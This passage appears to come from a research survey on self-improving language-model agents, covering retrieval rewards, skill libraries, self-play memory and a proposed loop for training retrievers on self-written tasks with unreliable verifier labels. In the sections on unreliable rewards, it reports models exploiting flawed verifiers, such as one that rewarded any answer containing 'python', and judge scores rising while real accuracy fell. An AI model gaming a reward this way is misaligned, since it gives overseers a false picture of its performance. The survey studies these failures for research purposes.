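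RAPO judges a borrowed step by its effect on the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy. If $H_b$ is the average entropy of the step before the borrowed one and $H_a$ that of the step after it, the retrieval reward is

$$z = H_b \tanh\left(2\,\frac{H_b - H_a}{H_b}\right)$$

If entropy falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the reward is 0.61. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 also halves it but gives a reward of only 0.15, because the agent was already fairly sure. A rise from 0.8 to 1.2 gives −0.61.

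RAPO averages these rewards over each attempt and converts them into a group advantage $A_{\text{ret}}$, as GRPO does. It then combines this with the ordinary advantage $A_{\text{acc}}$, which depends on the answer:

$$A = (1 + 0.2\,A_{\text{ret}})\,A_{\text{acc}}$$

When $A_{\text{ret}} = 1$, a correct attempt's advantage rises from +1 to +1.2, and a wrong attempt's falls from −1 to −1.2. Retrieval that made the agent confident therefore strengthens the training update whether the attempt was correct or wrong. If every attempt gets the same outcome, $A_{\text{acc}}$ is zero and the retrieval reward has no effect. A second adjustment gives slightly more weight to the agent's own words in attempts with borrowed steps. If 40% of an attempt is borrowed, the weight rises by 2%.

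These are average scores over ten mathematics and search benchmarks. The trained agents had no access to the store during testing:

| Model | GRPO | Best other reinforcement learning method | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.6 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 49.6 | 51.3 |

It is less clear why RAPO works. On the five search benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.9 with GRPO, 31.1 with borrowed steps but no retrieval reward, and 35.8 with both. The reward favours falling entropy and retrieval when the agent is unsure. Reversing either preference lowered the average to between 29 and 30, but reversing both gave 33.6, still better than no retrieval reward. That is odd if falling entropy identifies useful steps. RAPO also beat GRPO when every borrowed step was picked at random, so some of the benefit may come from interrupting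 the agent's usual behaviour.

GRPO had no access to the larger model's work, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. However, RAPO also beat GRPO when its store was built from weaker models, including Qwen2.5-3B, so a strong source isn't essential. The filter on the store and the ordinary reward both require known answers, though the retrieval reward doesn't.

### Skills that stop being useful

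A skill that helps a weak agent can hold back a stronger one. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often the agent succeeds when it has a given skill in view. New skills begin on trial and then become active. An active skill becomes stable if its success rate reaches 70%, and the system retires it if the rate falls below 40%. Of 318 retired skills, 57% had once been stable.

The success rate covers a skill's whole history, so the system reacts slowly to change. If a skill succeeded in 70 of its first 100 uses and then in only one of every five, its rate would take another 150 uses to fall to 40%. Every skill in view also gets the same credit for a success, whether or not it helped.

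Removing retirement lowered success modestly, from 92.4% to 91.4% on simulated household tasks and from 78.4% to 75.9% on simulated shopping, although it made the libraries about 30% larger. Each version had one training run.

Changing the library can also reduce an agent's performance. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, tested agents that had trained alongside their own skills. In one case, rewording the skills without changing their meaning lowered the success rate from 76.9% to 64.3%, barely above the 63.3% the agent achieved with no skills. Across six settings, the most harmful of three kinds of edit removed 52% to 93% of the gain from the skills. An agent can evidently depend on the exact wording of its skills. The solver in Skill Self-Play avoids this problem because it never reads the skills.

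### Does memory only recycle what the model knows?

A memory made from a model's own outputs contains no outside facts, and rearranging old notes won't produce any.

Rewriting notes without feedback can lose information. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skills without trying them on any task. After 30 rounds, agents using the rewritten skills averaged 15 points lower on one benchmark. The skills had drifted towards what each model would have written from the topic alone, and expert knowledge that the model lacked disappeared first.

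Feedback helps, though not reliably. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 42 experiments in which a model revised skills after seeing how attempts had gone. Only 11 produced a revised skill that was selected in validation tests, and in all 11 the model had seen failed attempts.

This suggests that a memory can add a record of what happened when the agent acted on something outside itself. *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added such a memory to Search Self-Play. When the solver fails a question, the system turns the failure into a skill that describes the trap and suggests better queries. The system deletes a skill that has been used at least three times if it has accompanied more wrong answers than right ones. Only the solver sees the skills.

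Average accuracy was 1.2 to 3.2 points higher than with Search Self-Play alone, depending on the model. For the two Qwen3 models, 1.8 to 2.2 points of the gain remained when the researchers switched the memory off after training, so most of the benefit was in the model's parameters by then. But the loop still uses the list of 50,000 known answers. An outside model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, also writes the skills, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge rather than from the record of failures.

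Skill Self-Play doesn't keep such records for tool calling. In the scheduling example, there is no calendar, and the proposer made up the message about free times along with the rest of the dialogue.

Memory could also preserve rare successes. If a solver succeeds on a question 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no successes 85% of the time. When an attempt does succeed, GRPO uses it for an update and then discards it, but a store could keep it for later use. RAPO is the closest test of this, but its default store holds another model's successes, and random steps also helped.

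The evidence is better on the proposer's side. In Skill Self-Play, tasks written without a skill had an average pass rate of about 75%, so many were rather easy. The library saved the patterns behind the better tasks. Freezing it stopped this and lowered performance by 2.3 points, but also stopped old skills from being revised or removed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the saved patterns contributed.

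The third possibility is new combinations, which can provide learnable information without new facts. In Skill Self-Play, one puzzle skill placed people in a row of neighbouring houses, and a newer skill extends it with clues that link those people to hobbies or nationalities. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines entries deliberately. Its memory lists the causes of the solver's mistakes and marks each as active or mastered, so the proposer can write a question that involves an active cause and a mastered one from the same area.

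Without documents, this loop brought Qwen3-8B to an average of 57.4 over nine reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8 for R-Zero and 53.9 for SPICE. The SPICE score comes from another research group's experiments. But a separate 4-billion-parameter model diagnosed the mistakes, and replacing it with a much larger one raised the score to 58.2. The diagnosis compares a failed attempt with one that gave the most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, correct reasoning can enter the memory as a mistake.

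## Whether relevance labels from self-written tasks can train the retriever

Among the systems covered so far, those that write their own questions leave the retriever unchanged, while Agentic-R, BRIDGE and CoSearch train their search components but depend on human answers for their labels. In their position paper, Liu and colleagues propose using self-written tasks both to train the solver and to produce the labels that train the search system.

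### Three practices

The proposal is a single paragraph that recommends three practices.

One approach is for the proposer to base its search queries on the solver's failures, disagreements between verifier judgments, or recurring errors. It then writes tasks that require the retrieved document, such as answering with citations or finding a contradiction between sources. For example, if the solver keeps answering 1887 when asked when the first Tay bridge opened, the proposer might look for texts that distinguish the two bridges.

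Another approach is to write several kinds of task from each document and introduce them in order of difficulty. For the collapse, an early task might be to judge whether a report supports a given cause, and a later one might be to name the cause from the evidence alone.

The remaining practice is to update the retriever, reranker and memory using "self-synthetic signals such as verifier-based relevance checks". Liu and colleagues don't explain what the verifier would check or how its outputs would become training examples.

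### One way to build the loop

The following algorithm is a reconstruction. It fills the gaps with parts that other systems have tried, and its numbers are only illustrative.

1. The proposer turns the solver's failures from the last round into search queries.
2. The retriever returns 20 passages per query, and the reranker chooses one for the proposer. One time in ten, the loop picks a lower-ranked passage at random instead.
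3. The proposer writes three different kinds of task from the passage, each with a reference answer. A data gate rejects malformed or ambiguous tasks.
4. The solver makes eight attempts at each task using the search tool. It learns from tasks with mixed results, and the pass rates determine the proposer's reward.
5. For each task, the retriever fetches 20 candidate passages, and the solver answers twice with each one in view. A passage counts as relevant if the verifier accepts both answers.
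6. The retriever and reranker train on these labels. The memory keeps queries that found relevant passages and deletes those that no longer do.
7. The next round starts with the updated components.

Step 5 takes 40 attempts per task, five times as many as the solver's own training.

The passage from which the proposer wrote a task is an easier label to obtain. It is presumably relevant to the task whether or not the solver succeeds. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) describes training retrievers on synthetic queries, using instructions that the system revises through feedback. It also tests adding labels for the source document to the usual training examples.

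These labels cover the question but not the solver's intermediate searches. If the proposer asks where the designer of the first Tay bridge was born, the source passage doesn't show which text the retriever should return when the solver searches for the designer's name. Any weakness in the questions would also affect the labels. Qian and colleagues found that most supposedly multi-hop questions in their Dr. Zero runs could be answered from the starting passage alone, so they would mostly train the retriever on simple lookups.

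### No known system closes the loop

Searches of research preprints found no 2026 system that trains a retriever or reranker entirely on self-written tasks. They would have missed one described only on a company's website. None of the nearest systems combines self-written questions and answers with a trained retriever or reranker:

| System | Questions | Reference answers | Search component or store that changes |
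|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | Proposer | Proposer | None |
| CoEvoKG | Proposer, with human questions filling gaps | Wikipedia graph, or people for the human questions | Store of evidence |
| AgentIR | Existing datasets | Existing datasets | Retriever |
| BRIDGE | Existing datasets | Existing datasets | Retriever |
| CoSearch | Existing datasets | Existing datasets | Reranker |

*AgentIR* (2026) trains a retriever on the searches an agent makes while answering existing questions, using only the attempts that end in a correct answer. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* describes a loop that needs no human answers but still uses human questions to choose what to ask about.

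The closest match is *CoEvoKG* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a system built around chains of linked Wikipedia articles. The proposer picks an answer from a chain and writes a question that takes at least two steps to solve. When the solver answers correctly and the stored evidence supports its route, the system adds the retrieved passages to the chain. The proposer can use them in later rounds, so successful searches change the material for future tasks.

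However, the retriever is again a fixed E5 model. Human-written questions also fill the places where no generated question passes the quality check, which were about 40% of places early in training and 25% later.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, Search Self-Play averaged 50.9% on six benchmarks. Writing questions from chains raised the average to 52.4%, adding new rewards raised it to 53.5%, and then storing the evidence the solver finds raised it to 54.1%. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the last gain, using a question-by-question comparison of the two models. This test can show that these two models differ, but not that another pair of training runs would differ in the same way, so the 0.6-point gain is weak evidence that storage helps.

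It may be possible to judge searches without reference answers. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) rewards an agent when the original question can be reconstructed from its search. On three models, this beat the next best method that uses no reference answers by 4.5% to 9.8%. The questions came from human datasets, and the reward trained the agent, not the retriever. A similar score might still help label passages.

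### How many of the labels would be right

Suppose one candidate passage in 20 is useful. The solver answers correctly 60% of the time with a useful passage and 10% of the time with a useless one, through luck or memory. These figures are invented to illustrate the case where useful passages are rare.

Among 1,000 passages, 50 are useful and 950 are useless. If one correct answer is enough to mark a passage as relevant, the loop marks 30 useful passages and 95 useless ones. Only 24% of the marked passages are useful:

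$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.24$$

Requiring two correct answers raises the share of correct labels to about 65% if the attempts are independent. A useful passage then passes 36% of the time and a useless one 1% of the time, which leaves 18 useful passages and about 9.5 useless ones. However, the loop now misses 32 of the 50 useful passages.

The attempts probably aren't independent, because the same model makes both. Suppose the solver remembers the answers to one question in ten and gets those right whatever it reads, while useless passages never help with the rest. The success rates on a single attempt are still 60% with useful passages and 10% with useless ones. But all 95 useless passages now pass the second attempt, along with about 19 useful ones. Requiring two successes therefore makes the labels worse in this case, since only 17% of them are right.

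The calculation also assumes that every reference answer is right. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in a human check of 500 self-written questions about images, 24% of the answers chosen by majority vote and 18% of those chosen by a model judge were wrong. If the proposer's reference answer gives 1887 as the year the first Tay bridge opened, the relevance check will mark passages about the replacement bridge as relevant and reject the passage that gives the correct year, 1878.

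### Repeated checks by related models

In Chen and colleagues' rerun of Dr. Zero, repeated checks by the same model did little to remove the errors that the proposer and solver shared. With six checks per question, the share of third-round attempts that repeated the proposer's wrong answer fell from 6.1% to 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 8.8% to 7.2% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

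Using a different solver didn't necessarily help either. Chen and colleagues saved 3,000 questions and had solvers with different training histories answer them. The table gives the percentage of shared wrong answers:

| Solver that answers the saved questions | 4-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's main solver | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Separate solver, trained on the same source documents | 6.4 | 8.7 |
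| Separate solver, trained on all documents | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Separate solver, trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Separate solver, trained on the other half of the documents | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The solvers shared far fewer errors with the proposer only if they had never trained on questions from the same document. Splitting the questions at random didn't ensure this, because two questions about one document could end up in different halves. CrossFit splits questions by document in a live training loop. Its figures were 3.0% and 3.7%, so the split solved only part of the problem. All the solvers start as the same model and can share errors from before the loop began.

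Retriever training could use the same precaution. The loop would split the document collection in half, train a solver on one half, and use that solver to label passages from the other. Nobody appears to have tried this.

Adding judges from other companies might help less than adding the same number of independent judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

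### Training on unreliable rewards

A retriever might still learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In the example with single attempts, 76% of the marked passages are useless, but a useful passage is six times as likely as a useless one to be marked. If the wrong labels are random, they have no consistent effect on the retriever, so the correct ones can still train it to favour useful passages.

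Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the corresponding problem for a model trained with GRPO. They define

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{right answer}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

and derive how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In this model, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. In experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, the direction of training also changed at $J = 0$.

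The passage labels in the example have a $J$ of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which looks high enough for training. But the theory is only a loose analogy here, because a retriever usually learns by a different method. The theory also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, so it doesn't cover a verifier that keeps making the same mistake about the same documents.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random and systematic verifier errors on short programming problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the rewards for a whole group of attempts, choosing the groups afresh each time. An 8-billion-parameter model's score stayed within one point of its normal 89.0% when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and fell by about two points at 30%. The uncertainty in these differences is larger than a point.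 Reversing a group's rewards flips the sign of its advantages, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its normal strength.

The results were less reassuring when a model replaced the test-running program as judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the solver reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% after 39 steps and finished at 65.2%, while the judge's scores kept rising. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and they point out that the random errors they tested don't represent persistent blind spots. A loop that generates its own labels is likely to have such blind spots, so tolerance for random errors is weak evidence that those labels would be good enough.

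Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. In one experiment they describe, a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced arithmetic accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A retriever could find similar shortcuts. If the solver tends to answer correctly when a passage repeats the question's wording, the retriever may learn to prefer such passages whether or not they contain the evidence.

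The survey also describes a verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time, close to the 24% in the example. It improved training when it adjusted the weights in a majority vote, but made training worse when it decided which answers to keep. This suggests that a loop should treat a relevance label as weak evidence, perhaps by scoring each passage over many attempts, rather than discard every passage that fails once.

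### What the model's own agreement can teach

If the verifier relies on agreement among the solver's attempts, more training may strengthen the errors. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer pushes the probability of the initially most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof assumes that the answer stays the most common and that each update makes it more probable.

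Their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model fit this. Majority-vote training initially worked as well as training on correct answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps at best. He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 individual problems with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's main answer was correct.

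Documents give a self-generated training loop more information than agreement alone, because the proposer can copy a reference answer from the text. He et al. consider rewards based on outside text more promising for long training. But the benefit depends on how much of the label comes from the text. If the model decides from its own knowledge whether a passage is relevant, the label again depends on the model's own judgment.

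The evidence on stores that learn from a model's own judgments is mixed. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that had to judge whether its own attempts had succeeded was right only 70% of the time. The lessons it wrote from those judgments gave a success rate of 51.2%, 4.8 points lower than lessons based on the real outcomes. In *EvoRAG* (2026), which updates a graph used for retrieval, accuracy varied by only 0.75% on average between feedback from a language model, from known answers and from ten PhD students. A model's feedback is evidently good enough in some settings, perhaps because judging one answer is easier than judging a long sequence of actions.

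### A retriever that returns familiar material

Even accurate labels could narrow the range of passages used for tasks. A passage counts as relevant when the solver can use it, so passages like those the solver has already mastered will tend to be labeled most relevant. The retriever then returns more of them, and the proposer writes more tasks from them.

Suppose two passages about the Tay collapse are equally likely to be selected at first. The solver succeeds 90% of the time with a short encyclopedia entry and 30% of the time with a technical report. If each round multiplies a passage's weight by its success rate, the encyclopedia entry's share rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The solver could have learned more from the technical report, but the retriever now rarely selects it. A passage that the retriever never returns gets no label, so the loop cannot correct the mistake of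 excluding it.

The labels also become less informative as the solver improves. Suppose it has learned most of the answers, and now answers correctly 90% of the time with useful passages and 70% of the time with useless ones. If one passage in 20 is useful and the solver gets a single attempt, only about 6% of the marked passages are useful, and $J$ drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The retriever's labels would therefore be least informative on the material the solver has learned most thoroughly.

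One difficulty is that a single relevance label can't serve both the solver and the proposer. The solver needs passages it can use to answer a question, and a preference for clear, familiar text may help with that, but the proposer needs passages that lead to tasks the solver can't yet do reliably.

*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) separates selecting evidence for training from retrieving it for answering. It trains a selector to choose evidence that the model can only just handle, freezes the selector, and trains the model to answer from that evidence. These two training steps then repeat. After training, the model uses documents from an ordinary retriever instead of the selector. A model that trains on its own tasks could similarly use one ranking for practice and another for answering. The practice ranking would favour passages whose tasks have middling pass rates, much as WIST does for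 topics.

### Checks that could expose these failures

The most useful check may be to have the solver try each task without any passage. Tan and colleagues note that a correct answer doesn't show that the task needed a real search. If the solver can answer from memory, its success with a passage is almost no evidence that the passage helped. In the example with remembered answers, dropping those tasks would remove all 95 false labels. If the check only reduced the success rate with useless passages from 10% to 2%, and left the rate with useful ones at 60%, 61% of labels would be right after a single attempt. That is nearly as accurate as requiring two independent successes, and it keeps more of the useful passages.

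This control can't detect a wrong reference answer that a passage appears to support. A held-out set of human questions can reveal the resulting damage, especially if researchers test the current solver with both the original retriever and the updated one. If the updated retriever does better on the loop's own tasks but worse on the human questions, the labels used to train it are probably faulty. Researchers could use the human questions only for monitoring, so the loop would still train without human answers.

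Monitoring won't repair a loop that is already learning from bad labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a trusted verifier had to replace the faulty one every second step to prevent a collapse. In another, correct answers for 20% of the problems were enough when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not at random. Having people check a small number of labels might therefore help a lot if they concentrate on suspicious ones.

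The retriever also gets no feedback on passages it never returns, a problem that exploration addresses. The reconstructed loop sometimes gives the proposer a lower-ranked passage, and it should do the same when labelling candidates. Sampling from the retriever's top few hundred results would probably work better than sampling from the whole corpus, where almost every passage is irrelevant. The loop also has to record how it chose each passage. Otherwise, frequently returned passages will look more useful only because the solver has had more chances to succeed with them.

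Fresh documents can help test both the labels and the retriever. If a document reports events from after the model's original training, the solver is less likely to already know the answer, so its success is better evidence that the passage helped. Testing the retriever on documents kept out of the loop can show whether it has learned a general skill or only memorised which old passages tend to earn good labels. However, fresh documents will do little for training if the retriever prefers familiar text and ranks them too low for the proposer to see.
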